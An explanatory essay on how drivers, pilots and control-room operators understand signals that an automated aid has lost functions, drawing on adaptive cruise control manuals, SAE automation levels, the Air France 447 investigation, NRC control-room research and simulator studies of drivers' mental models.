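# How users understand signalled limits on what automated aids can do

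## What a signalled limit is and what a user has to understand

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driving aid that holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, as far as its limited braking power allows. It measures the gap with a forward sensor, usually a radar, and heavy rain can weaken the radar signal until the aid no longer detects the car in front. According to an owner's manual from Mopar, the parts and service brand of the carmaker Stellantis, a chime then sounds, the instrument cluster displays "ACC/FCW Unavailable Wipe Front Radar Sensor", and the ACC deactivates. (FCW is forward collision warning, an alert that depends on the same sensor.) An older kind of cruise control, which only holds a fixed speed, stays available. When the rain stops, the ACC returns to an "off" state, and the driver has to reactivate it.

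Autopilots, control-room systems, medical devices and programs that give advice all have equivalents of this message, and the same terms apply to them. A scope limit is a restriction on what an automated aid can do, set by its design or caused by a fault. A limit signal is any message, sound, display change or vibration from which the user learns that a scope limit now applies. In the rain case, it is the chime together with the words. A silent failure occurs when the aid loses a capability and either does not detect the loss or does not report it. Kia's manual page *Smart Cruise Control disabled* warns drivers that the system may not operate properly even when no message appears.

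### Boundary, fault and shutdown

A driver who reads "unavailable" could take it to mean that the car has met conditions the aid was not designed for, that something has broken, or that the aid has switched off. Each situation calls for different behaviour.

An aid's design boundary is the edge of the conditions it was built for. In driving, engineers call those conditions the "operational design domain". The standard reference, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), gives the example of adaptive cruise control (ACC) designed for controlled-access freeways in fair weather. Heavy rain takes that ACC past its boundary even though every part of it works. The boundary need not be sharp. In another of the standard's examples, a highway system requires visible lane lines but can get through a short stretch of faded ones by using a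 digital map or following the vehicle ahead, among other means. It hands over to the driver only when a later stretch stays unreadable for longer.

A fault is a malfunction, in the aid or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the aid from reliably doing its part. SAE International excludes temporary lapses caused by a driver-support aid's inherent design limits. The practical difference for the user is that such a lapse usually ends when the weather or the road changes, whereas a fault remains until it is repaired.

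Either of these two causes can lead to shutdown or to a degraded mode, in which the aid keeps working with fewer functions or weaker protections. The equivalent for an aid that advises instead of acting, such as a diagnostic program, is abstention, in which it declines to answer a case that it estimates to be outside its competence.

Real messages blur these distinctions. According to Kia's manual, snow or rain on the radar can "limit or disable" the cruise control, and the car shows the same message, "Driver Assistance system limited", in both cases. The master warning light also comes on, although nothing has malfunctioned, according to the manual. The light and message go out after a certain period, so their absence doesn't prove that the radar is clear. Mopar's message instead leaves the cause unclear, since it can mean rain or a sensor that a dealer needs to realign. The driver is supposed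 to judge by how often the message appears. If it appears more than once on every trip, without rain, snow or mud, that suggests the sensor needs realigning. A 2020 Ram pickup can display both "ACC/FCW Unavailable" and "ACC/FCW Limited Functionality", each followed by an instruction to clean something, so the driver has to catch one or two words at speed to know which state the truck is in.

Experience with one car does not transfer safely to the next. In the 2025 Nissan Leaf, a blocked front radar turns off three named systems, and the driver has to park, turn the car off, clear the sensor and restart. In the Mopar case, the driver only has to reactivate the adaptive cruise control once the rain has passed.

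### Why partial loss is harder to understand than total loss

After a shutdown, the user only has to understand that they must do everything themselves. A degraded mode is harder to understand because the user has to learn on the spot which tasks the aid still does, while the aid continues to behave in ways that look normal. For example, a driver whose car still brakes, but too weakly, has reason to think the car is handling the braking.

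Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013), in *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures*, put drivers in that position. Forty-eight people drove a moving-base simulator at up to 110 km/h with adaptive cruise control (ACC) that kept a two-second gap. None used ACC regularly, and the researchers did not tell them it would fail. Each failure followed a drive in which the ACC had worked properly in the same traffic. Then the car ahead braked to a standstill. In one condition the ACC did not brake at all, which left a little over five seconds before impact. In another it braked at reduced strength, which left eight to nine seconds. Drivers with the partial failure crashed more often despite having more time. Nine of 21 hit the car ahead, compared with three of 22 when braking failed completely. The researchers suggest that drivers felt the car begin to slow, assumed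 the ACC was working, and realised too late that it would not brake hard enough.

That explanation is plausible, but it rests on twelve crashes, and other results complicate it. The partial-failure crashes averaged 36 km/h, against 82 km/h for the others. Drivers who avoided a crash also kept larger safety margins when the car had braked a little. A year later, *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures* (Strand, Nilsson and colleagues, 2014) tested 36 people with complete, severe and moderate braking failures. Drivers handled complete failures worse than partial ones, the opposite of the earlier ranking.

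The two findings are easier to reconcile if partial loss is harder to notice but easier to cope with once noticed, because the aid still partly works. This seems to be the case. Nilsson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, suggesting that the safest arrangement would be a car that brakes as hard as it still can while the driver knows that something is wrong. Their drivers got no warning, so the experiment measured how well people could recognise a failure from the aid's behaviour. It did not test whether a signal would have removed the difference between partial and total loss, though the researchers expected a signal to help.

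Some limits also have fewer visible cues than others. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006), a study of an ACC display, contrasts two limits. When the car ahead brakes harder than the ACC can, the driver can see the cause through the windscreen. When rain degrades the sensor, the car ahead does nothing unusual, and the rain is only a rough clue because the radar may work in one downpour and fail in another.

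### Four things to grasp

A user who has understood a limit signal knows four things:

1. that a limit now applies;
2. which functions have gone;
3. which functions remain;
4. what the user now has to do.

A user can get the first right and the rest wrong. Suppose a driver in the Mopar case is on a motorway. She hears the chime, reads the message and correctly concludes that the rain has affected her cruise control. She wrongly assumes that collision warning still works, because she thinks of it as a safety feature and not as part of cruise control. When she presses the cruise button and the car holds its speed, she takes this for a weaker form of ACC. It is fixed-speed cruise control, which, as SAE International notes, does not respond to external events at all, so the car will hold its speed towards the lorry in front. Then she follows the one instruction on the display and pulls over in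 the spray to wipe the radar. But according to the manual, drivers should examine the sensor only if weather is not the cause, and in this car the sensor is at the windscreen by the rear-view mirror, where most people would not look for a "front radar". She needed to keep her distance from the traffic herself, and switch the ACC back on once the rain had cleared.

The driver is invented, but the wording allows each of her mistakes. The message does at least mention the collision warning, if she knows what "FCW" means. Other displays don't mention every function that has been lost. Volvo Cars' fault-tracing page, *Adaptive cruise control*, lists the message "Radar blocked See manual", and the driver has to read the manual to learn that Distance Warning and Collision Warning with Auto Brake have stopped as well. For heavy rain, the same page lists the appropriate response as "No action", which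 is correct advice about the sensor but doesn't tell the driver what she must do to keep driving safely.

Displays differ in how many of the four things they are designed to convey. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 publications on interfaces that keep users aware of what state an automated system is in. Simple designs show only whether the automation is on. More detailed ones show what the vehicle can and cannot do, or what the driver has to do at that moment. The review also found no common vocabulary for naming the modes, even though displays usually show them in words.

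### The levels of driving automation

The fourth item, what the user has to do, depends on the user's role before the signal. In cars, which supply much of the evidence on limit signals, that role is usually described on SAE International's scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 aid, such as ACC, controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 aid controls both, while the driver still watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its design domain, and the person in the driver's seat may stop supervising but must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help, but it also works only within its design domain. A Level 5 system is not limited to a design domain.

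A chime therefore means different things in different cars. At Level 3 it is a takeover request, a signal telling the user to resume control. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. This period between the signal and the moment the user must have acted is called the lead time. A Level 1 or 2 aid does not have to give the driver any lead time. In one of the standard's examples, a steering aid loses a camera and stops steering at the same moment as the message appears. The driver of a car with ACC is supposed to watch both the road and the ACC and not wait for an alert. Under the standard, only Level 3 and 4 systems monitor and enforce the limits of their own domain, so an ACC can keep running past its limits without any signal.

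*Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) cites a 2018 survey by Bobbie Seppelt and colleagues in which people could tell driver assistance from full automation but had trouble telling apart the levels between them on this scale. Those are the levels at which it matters most whether a person should already be supervising or may wait for a request to take over.

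### Mental models, trust, reliance and compliance

A user who receives a limit signal already has a mental model of the aid, made up of working beliefs about what it does, when it fails and what it will do next. Novakazi describes such models as mostly static knowledge of a system's features, how its parts work together and how they should behave under various conditions. These models can be wrong in ways that a briefing does not correct. In a 1995 simulator study by L. Nilsson, five of ten drivers ran into a queue of stationary cars that their ACC could not take into account. According to Nilsson and colleagues, the drivers had received information about the ACC's limits beforehand. Seppelt and Lee attribute the drivers' failure to intervene to a belief that the ACC could deal with the queue. Drivers can evidently know about a limit without recognising it on the road. The invented motorway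 driver did not know which mode was active, a related problem that researchers call mode confusion.

*Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, distinct from a belief or an action, that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the aid's actual capability. Too much trust can lead to accidents like the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. Too little trust is also a problem. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Their concept of "functional specificity", the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes one function of an aid from another, is particularly useful when an aid loses only part of its capability.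 In the rain, trust in the gap-keeping should fall to nothing while trust in the fixed-speed control stays where it was. A driver who feels only a general unease about "the cruise control" will trust the gap-keeping too much or the fixed-speed control too little.

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two ways people use a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning when one comes. Reliance is leaving the task to the aid while it gives no warning, though Lee and See use the word more loosely, for any use of automation.

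Reliance goes wrong when a driver in sleet sees no message and concludes that the radar is working, an inference Kia's tip warns against. Compliance can go wrong when a driver learns from accurate experience. Mopar's "Unavailable" message sometimes appears in tunnels with reflective tiles or, rarely, when the radar has no vehicle or object to track. A commuter who drives through such a tunnel every day may learn that the message rarely matters, and then ignore it in heavy rain with a lorry ahead.

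## Listing the ways the aid can lose functions

Whoever writes a message about which functions an aid has lost and which remain must first know what they are. For most aids this is too much to remember, so the work starts with a table. Each row is one degraded mode, and the columns record what causes it, what the user loses, what still works, whether the aid can detect the change, and how normal function comes back.

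The columns for lost and remaining functions supply the content of the limit signal. The detection column shows whether a signal is possible. A "no" there marks a silent failure, which users have to learn about beforehand or notice for themselves. The last column shows how the limit ends. A user who doesn't know this may work around the limit for too long or assume too early that it is over.

Engineers often already have a list of failures sorted by component. It can help fill in the table but can't replace it, because one blocked sensor can disable five functions, and the same function can be lost through five different faults. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard, has rules relevant to both the list and the table. It requires designers to tell the user about "automation performance decrements, potential failures, and malfunctions".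 It also requires fault detection to identify unambiguously which component has failed. The second rule appears among others about removing and replacing defective parts, and technicians need that information. A pilot or controller needs to know what the failed component was doing for them, and a designer could follow the component rule without telling them.

### A table for the Airbus A330

In an Airbus A330 the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move the control surfaces. Airbus calls the rules they use for this "control laws". Under normal law the computers limit how steeply the aircraft can pitch and bank, how much g-force a manoeuvre can produce, and how fast the aircraft can go. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Beyond a certain angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Under normal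 law the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back.

Alternate law has fewer of these protections. The stick still controls pitch much as before, but in the alternate 2 version it moves the roll surfaces directly. Under direct law, the stick moves all the surfaces directly and the protections are gone. In both alternate and direct law, a spoken stall warning replaces the protection against stalling.

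Three Pitot probes (tubes facing into the airflow) measure pressure, from which three separate units each calculate an airspeed for the flight-control computers. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers drop it and use the average of the remaining two. If those two then also differ too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2. They do the same if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

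The table below covers a single cause, the loss of reliable airspeed in cruise.

| Degraded mode | Trigger | Lost | Remains | Does the aircraft detect it? | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot off | Speeds disagree | Automatic control of the flight path | Manual flying | Yes: alarm, light and message | Pilot re-engages it once speeds agree |
| Autothrust off | Speeds disagree | Automatic control of engine thrust | Thrust stays at its last value until the pilot changes it | Yes: message, and a chime every five seconds | Pilot re-engages it once speeds agree |
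| Flight director bars gone | Fewer than two valid speeds | On-screen guidance for pitch and roll | The flight director stays switched on, with its button lit | Yes: the bars vanish | Automatic, after about a second of agreement |
| Alternate 2 law | Speeds disagree or drop sharply | Stall protection, among others | Pitch control, g-force protection, stall warning | Yes: message | In 12 of 13 similar incidents, not before the end of the flight |
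| Stall warning silent | All three measured speeds below 60 knots | The spoken warning | Shaking of the airframe in a stall | It detects the low speeds but gives no signal that the warning is off | Automatic, when a speed reading recovers |
| Two speeds wrong by the same amount | Ice in two probes | A true speed reading | Everything appears to work | No | When the ice clears |

The last row is the easiest to leave out of a component list, because the computers test whether the speeds agree but can't directly test whether they are right. French investigators examined 13 incidents of lost airspeed on other flights and found seven in which the crew had switched an autopilot back on during the event. In two of the seven, the speeds that made this possible agreed with each other but were both false. An autopilot working from a speed that is too low can move the control surfaces too far. In December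 2010 the European regulator responded by instructing crews to wait until the speeds had been plausible for 30 seconds before reconnecting the autopilot.

### What makes a limit hard to understand

Some rows are much harder for a user to grasp than others, and the table helps to predict which.

A sudden loss happens at a moment the user can notice. When the autopilot disconnects, an alarm goes off and the pilot takes control. A gradual loss has no such moment. Tesla's visibility warnings, for example, are for losses like fog thickening in front of a car's camera, and the designer has to decide how much loss counts as the limit. By the time the warning appears, users may have adapted to the poorer performance, or they may find the message arbitrary because nothing seems to have changed in the last few seconds.

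It also matters whether users can tell the cause from their surroundings. Seppelt and Lee's contrast between a hard-braking car and a rain-weakened radar also applies to aircraft. Ice crystals at high altitude bounce off the outside of a Pitot probe and collect inside the tube, so no ice is visible. Crews in the 13 incidents had seen nothing significant on the weather radar along their chosen path, and only three reported hearing or seeing what they took for rain or ice.

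Losses also differ in how many functions go at once. A driver who loses one function can match one message to one change, but the A330 pilot sees four or five changes within seconds and has to infer the cause. The FAA standard recommends that warning systems let users identify the first event in a series of alarms. This helps, though the first alarm may itself be a consequence. On the A330, the most noticeable first event is the autopilot disconnecting, which can happen for many reasons.

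I would guess from the table that the hardest distinction is between limits that end when their cause ends and limits that latch, which stay in force until someone resets the system or the trip ends.

After a single fault, some of the A330's functions return on their own and others don't. The ice usually clears in a minute or two, and the speeds and guidance bars then reappear automatically. But the pilot has to re-engage the autopilot, and the control law generally stays in alternate. A pilot who sees the speeds and bars return has good reason to think the trouble is over, even though the aircraft can still stall.

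### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Shortly after 2:10 ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes. The autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate 2 almost at once, and the crew lost the autothrust and guidance bars a few seconds later. The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. It hit the ocean at 2:14, killing everyone on board.

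The original fault was brief. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display did so for 61 seconds at most. The remaining functions were enough to keep flying. In a simulation of the first minute with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

The central fault screen, called ECAM, showed the pilots a list of consequences: the loss of the autopilot and autothrust, and the change to alternate law. Several of the aircraft's systems had detected that the speeds disagreed, but each produced messages only about the effects on itself, so no message showed the disagreement. Crews learn to use this screen to find the right procedure, but in this case it did not lead them to one.

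Some of the messages were also misleading about which functions still worked. "PROT LOST" appeared with the change to alternate law, but the g-force protection was still working. The only explicit sign of which level of alternate law applied was a red flag, "SPD LIM", beside the speed scale. ECAM displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which the investigators thought could lead a crew to fear flying too fast and raise the nose. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between when the autopilot disconnected and when the long stall warning began.

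The guidance bars disappeared and reappeared several times. When they reappeared, they were in a different mode, with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. A pilot who thought the bars showed how to hold cruise altitude could have followed them into a climb. The investigators recommended reviewing whether the bars should reappear without any action from the crew.

The cockpit recording shows part of what the crew understood. About ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, both pilots remarked that they had lost their speed indications. The pilot who was not flying also read out the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure or mentioned the stall warning, which at one stage sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

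From this the investigators concluded that the crew probably never realised they were dealing with a "simple" loss of three speed sources, and never understood they were stalling. They were less certain why. The pilot flying may not have grasped what alternate law implied, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, or been following the flight director bars. The recordings don't show which of these explanations is right, and more than one could be. In any case, reading "alternate law" aloud is weak evidence that a person knows which protections have been lost.

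The other 13 incidents suggest that other crews were similarly confused. The investigators found no sign that any of those crews had applied the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and four did not identify the problem. Crews who heard the stall warning in such events mostly found it surprising or irrelevant. Still, the crews kept within about a thousand feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents. So a crew could misunderstand the limit and still fly safely if they held the aircraft steady. On Air France 447, the misunderstanding was combined with abrupt control inputs, which left very little time to correct it.

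The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447* described pilots as so dependent on their computers that a crisis like this left them helpless. It quoted Roger Rapoport, who has written a book about the crash, as saying that modern pilots "are not trained to fly at high altitude". The claim about training has support, since neither co-pilot had practised manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. "Helpless" is an interpretation that fits poorly with an aircraft that would have stayed close to level if left alone, and it draws attention away from the missing message. The investigators asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning for cases where the computers detect this kind of fault. A table sorted by cause would have shown the gap, because every row for lost airspeed would have listed signals for the effects of the loss but none for the loss itself.

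### When the detector needs the failed sensor

The stall warning on the same flight shows a second way the list can be wrong. A designer who lists "stall warning" under "what remains" has to check what the warning depends on. On the A330, it compares the measured angle of attack with a threshold that varies with Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. The aircraft calculates Mach number using measurements from the Pitot probes.

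In the first seconds the warning sounded twice and stopped sooner than it should have. The iced probes had probably produced a false, very low Mach number, which raised the warning threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the angle the aircraft had reached. One pilot asked, "What is that?" The investigators thought he may have been dismissing a warning that made no sense to him, and it was so brief that he had little reason to take it seriously.

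Later, with the aircraft deep in the stall, the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors, so the stall warning stopped. It started again when the pilot pushed the nose down and the readings became valid, and stopped when he pulled up. At least twice he seems to have responded to its return by pulling up. This pattern was badly misleading for a pilot trying to work out which way to move the stick, but recovery was probably out of reach by this time, so the effect on the outcome may have been small.

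Designers of control rooms face the same dependency in a quieter form. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a research report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates it with a water tank. Suppose a display shows the level, the flow in and the flow out, each with its own sensor. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the operator sees a rising level with equal flows, which is impossible, and suspects a sensor. Now suppose the designer saves a sensor by calculating the inflow:

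inflow = outflow + rate at which the volume in the tank rises

The false rise in level now produces a false rise in inflow. The three values agree perfectly, so the tank appears to the operator to be filling.

Reising and Sanderson, whose experiments NRC reviews, tested whether 44 students running a simulated pasteurising plant could tell a process failure from a sensor failure. Half used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, and half used a graphical display that draws the relationships between values as shapes. In each group, some students had the full set of sensors and others had the minimum. Of the four conditions, the graphical display gave the best results with the full set and the worst with the minimum. In every condition except the best, fewer than half the diagnoses were correct.

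### Nuclear control rooms

The NRC did this research to give its staff a basis for reviewing digital control rooms. In 2008 it had identified 64 open questions about human performance with new plant technology and ranked them with help from 14 outside experts. Operating with degraded instruments and controls was among the 20 in the top category. The researchers then reviewed standards, experiments and records of plant events, analysed how failures in a digital feedwater system would affect operators, and had the resulting guidance peer-reviewed. They use "degraded" for everything from a minor loss to complete failure, which is broader than a degraded mode as defined here.

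The most realistic experiment in the review comes from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Two crews handled simulated accidents, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in five scenarios. The instruments worked in one scenario, and some readings were missing or false in the other four. The crews noticed the bad readings in most scenarios. Typically someone pointed out a suspicious value to the whole crew, who compared it with other indicators. Sometimes they opened a valve that should have changed the reading and saw that the reading stayed the same. They missed failures when they were busy with another part of the accident or with the details of a procedure.

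Even when the crews noticed an instrument failure, they were confused at first and needed more time. Some failures led them to the wrong procedure. They trusted the displays less after false readings than after missing ones, which is a reason to blank a value the system has identified as bad. The study had only two crews, so it can show that these problems occur but not how often.

In a graphical display, one failure can also affect the whole picture. Moray and colleagues studied a display that joined the values from 35 sensors into a single curve representing the plant's steam cycle. It generally helped people detect and diagnose faults. But when one sensor failed, the curve lost its physical meaning, whereas a row of ordinary gauges would have left 34 readings usable. The researchers noted this but didn't separately measure its effect on diagnosis. St-Cyr and Vicente similarly found in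 later experiments that random error in the sensor readings hurt students' performance more when they relied on graphical shapes. NRC doesn't conclude that plants should avoid such displays, since they help operators in unexpected events, and it warns that most of these studies used students and very simple simulated plants.

Kim and Seong's method may be the most useful idea in the review for the person filling in the table. They propose using a plant simulator to record the pattern of readings that each serious accident and each sensor failure would produce. Where an accident and a sensor failure produce similar patterns, an operator could mistake a broken sensor for an accident. In effect, this adds a column to the table for what else the user might think has happened. Doing it for every display in a plant would take a lot of work, so NRC suggests concentrating on the displays and actions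 most important to safety.

Since July 2020 the resulting guidance has been a section of NUREG-0700, the document NRC staff use to review control-room interfaces. The guidance applies to every type of display and control. The supporting research supports using alarms for degraded instruments, marking data that the system cannot validate, and visibly distinguishing values measured by a sensor from those derived by a computer. NRC acknowledges that this distinction will be difficult to maintain because digital plants derive much of their safety-critical information. The review also cites work showing that operators may be unable to manage a degraded condition even after it is detected.

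### Air traffic control

Engineers speak of graceful degradation when a system loses functions in steps and people can keep working at each step. Whether a step is graceful depends partly on what those people have to relearn. The FAA standard describes an early version of STARS, a system for controllers who handle traffic around airports. Its full-service and emergency levels had different ways of using the mouse and different codes for showing status. A controller would have had to switch to a less familiar interface just when something had failed. A human factors team recommended giving both levels the same codes, commands and data formats. A list of the functions available at each level would not have shown this problem, because the emergency level could keep a function but change how the controller had to operate it.

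The standard divides fault handling into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation, and acknowledges that the automation may fail to detect a fault. People must then detect it themselves, but they are not reliable monitors. According to the FAA, people with other tasks to do have become worse at monitoring automation in as little as 20 minutes in the laboratory. They may find failures more easily when they are also controlling something. The standard therefore recommends no more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring at a time, and requires that people can still take over safely without relying on skills that have faded through use of the automation. These design rules are based largely on general research into attention, so they give little indication of how often working controllers catch a particular kind of failure.

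Air France 447 is one case in which an aid on the ground lost functions. The aircraft was beyond radar coverage, and controllers depended on radio reports of its position. Radio contact over that part of the Atlantic was often poor, so the Brazilian controller was not surprised to hear nothing. Controllers in Senegal were using a new system still under trial. An error in the format of the flight plan had prevented the aircraft from connecting to it, and the system showed them a picture of the flight unrelated to its real position. If the aircraft had been connected, its loss of altitude would have set off an alert.

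Each control centre expected another to raise any problem. The Brazilian controller assumed that Dakar would call if the flight did not appear within three minutes of its expected entry, while the Dakar controller was waiting to hear from Sal, in Cape Verde. About six hours passed between the crew's next expected report and the first emergency message. The table for a system like this needs a separate row for "no report received" that gives the time after which silence counts as a failure and names the person who must act on it.

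## What users believe about the limits, and how to correct it before first use

Many users form beliefs about which functions an aid can lose before they first switch it on. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements on the National Advanced Driving Simulator*, Moeckli, Brown and colleagues (2015) tested 24 drivers whose own cars had adaptive cruise control (ACC). Only two understood that their ACC did not detect stopped vehicles.

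DeGuzman's doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), cites a 2008 survey in which 72% of drivers were unaware of the limitations of their own ACC, and a 2016 survey in which only 17% of respondents correctly answered a question testing their understanding of ACC. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues point out in *Do I have it?* (2026) that many drivers also misjudge what automation their car has.

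### Names, advertising, instructions and experience

Volvo's Pilot Assist is a Level 2 aid, and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system. A buyer could not tell from the names which one lets the driver stop supervising.

In a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of the American motoring organisation AAA, 90 people drove the same car with the same driving aid. Half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and received an upbeat briefing about its capabilities and convenience. The other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received a briefing that put more emphasis on its limits and the driver's responsibility. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, the AutonoDrive group came away more confident, and some of them were overconfident. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the effect of the name alone is unknown.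 Buyers probably encounter both together in a showroom too, but a designer who can change only the name can't count on the whole effect. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025) treats the name as part of the display and studies it alongside written reminders of the driver's responsibility.

There is less direct evidence about advertising. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues assume that new users arrive with ideas from advertisements, news reports and conversations with other people. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

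Drivers' preconceptions can persist despite a briefing and a clear display. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) took 16 drivers onto a city highway in Gothenburg in a modified Volvo. The car's Level 2 aid was real, but its "Level 3 system" was a hidden person driving from the back seat. All the participants drove cars with ACC in daily life, and the researchers first explained what both modes could and couldn't do. Each driver used two displays, one designed to be more explicit about what the car could do and what the driver had to do. With both displays, drivers omitted necessary actions, took wrong ones and confused the modes. The researchers traced many of these errors to what the drivers had expected such systems to be. A study of 16 people thinking aloud can show that this happens, but not how much misuse comes from preconceptions. The researchers also did not set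 out to measure which display worked better.

Instructions can also mislead users about a system's limits. DeGuzman describes a 2018 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which one group's training played down the limits of an automated driving system and another group's training stressed them. The first group reported more trust and was slower to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the road.

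After the purchase, drivers learn about their aids mostly in the car. In the surveys DeGuzman reviews, the most common methods were trial and error and reading the owner's manual. Experience has mixed effects on behaviour. In one on-road study, drivers experienced with ACC and lane-keeping spent more time looking at a secondary task than newcomers did. In another study, experienced ACC users took over sooner than non-users when an event affected the ACC. Experienced users may have been both less attentive in general and quicker to recognise trouble, though the two studies tested different people.

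### How researchers measure a mental model

Researchers usually measure these beliefs with a questionnaire. Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022) used one with 75 statements about the functions, capabilities and limitations of ACC. Before and after training, drivers rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and averaged them. During the drive, the drivers also answered recorded questions aloud about the state of the ACC. These spoken answers are a useful check because a driver may know something at a desk but fail to recall it while driving.

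The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* compared a group with "strong" mental models of adaptive cruise control, who averaged 93% for accuracy, with a "weak" group, who averaged 66%. If a questionnaire has equal numbers of true and false statements, someone who answers at random will get about half of them right, so a score of 66% is closer to guessing than to 93%.

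Designers also need to know how complete a user's mental model is. Accuracy is whether the user's beliefs are right, while completeness is how many of the relevant facts the user has any belief about. A driver who describes three limits perfectly but knows of no others has an accurate model with large gaps. Accuracy and completeness can move in opposite directions, as they did in one of the road studies below.

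Drivers who overestimate what an aid can do are in more immediate danger than those who underestimate it. DeGuzman counted the two kinds of error separately and asked how confident people were in each. She also used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one of the answers.

Suppose a questionnaire describes ten situations that an aid can handle and ten that it can't. Let H be the share of the first ten in which a driver says the aid will cope, and F the share of the second ten in which she says the same. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Then:

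sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose the driver starts with H at 0.9 and F at 0.5. Her d′ is 1.28 and her c is −0.64, which means she leans towards trusting the aid. She then watches a video full of warnings, and H falls to 0.5 and F to 0.1. She now recognises nine of the ten limits, up from five, and a test covering only limits would show a large improvement. But her d′ is still 1.28, and only c has changed, to +0.64. She has become warier of everything and now distrusts the aid in five of the ten situations it handles well, up from one, so she still gets 14 of the 20 answers right.

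Questions about scenarios come closer to what a driver has to do on the road. Manser and colleagues asked 48 people how they would expect the vehicle to respond in each situation and what they would do first. Each person drove a simulator four times, twice with a Level 3 system and twice with a Level 4 system. Their mental models were more accurate for Level 4, however much exposure they had, but they may not have understood it better. When the simulated lane lines faded or a motorcycle moved in ahead, the Level 4 car coped, while the Level 3 car wandered in its lane or followed too closely, so a driver who simply assumed that the car would cope would have been right only about Level 4.

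DeGuzman used dashcam clips for a similar purpose. Some showed situations that called for a takeover, and others did not. Interviews are slower and harder to score, but they are the best way to find out why someone gave a wrong answer, and they can reveal beliefs that no one thought to ask about in the questionnaire.

### Limits that drivers hear about and never meet

In a simulator experiment published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems combined a questionnaire with a measure of behaviour. The fullest account is in Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*. They chose 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of an ACC, including all the problems it would have on the drive. Another read an idealised description that omitted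 those problems. The third read a description with extra problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway with the same ACC, three times in six weeks.

Participants worked on a visual side task while driving, and the researchers recorded how often they completed it, reasoning that a driver who expects trouble will pause the side task. Drivers given the correct description paused it when a potentially critical situation was coming up. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had run into a problem once, and then did so in similar situations on later drives. Trust fell steadily in the group with the idealised description and rose in both groups that had known of the problems beforehand.

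The three groups started with different beliefs, which gradually converged on those of the correctly informed group. Drivers in the last group, who had been warned about extra problems, tended to drop these from their mental models. The side task showed that by the second drive they were already less watchful in the situations they had been warned about.

Drivers in the simulator who stopped expecting the extra problems ended up with a more accurate picture of the ACC, because those problems did not exist. But a driver cannot tell a limit that doesn't exist from one that is real but rare, because in both cases nothing happens on drive after drive.

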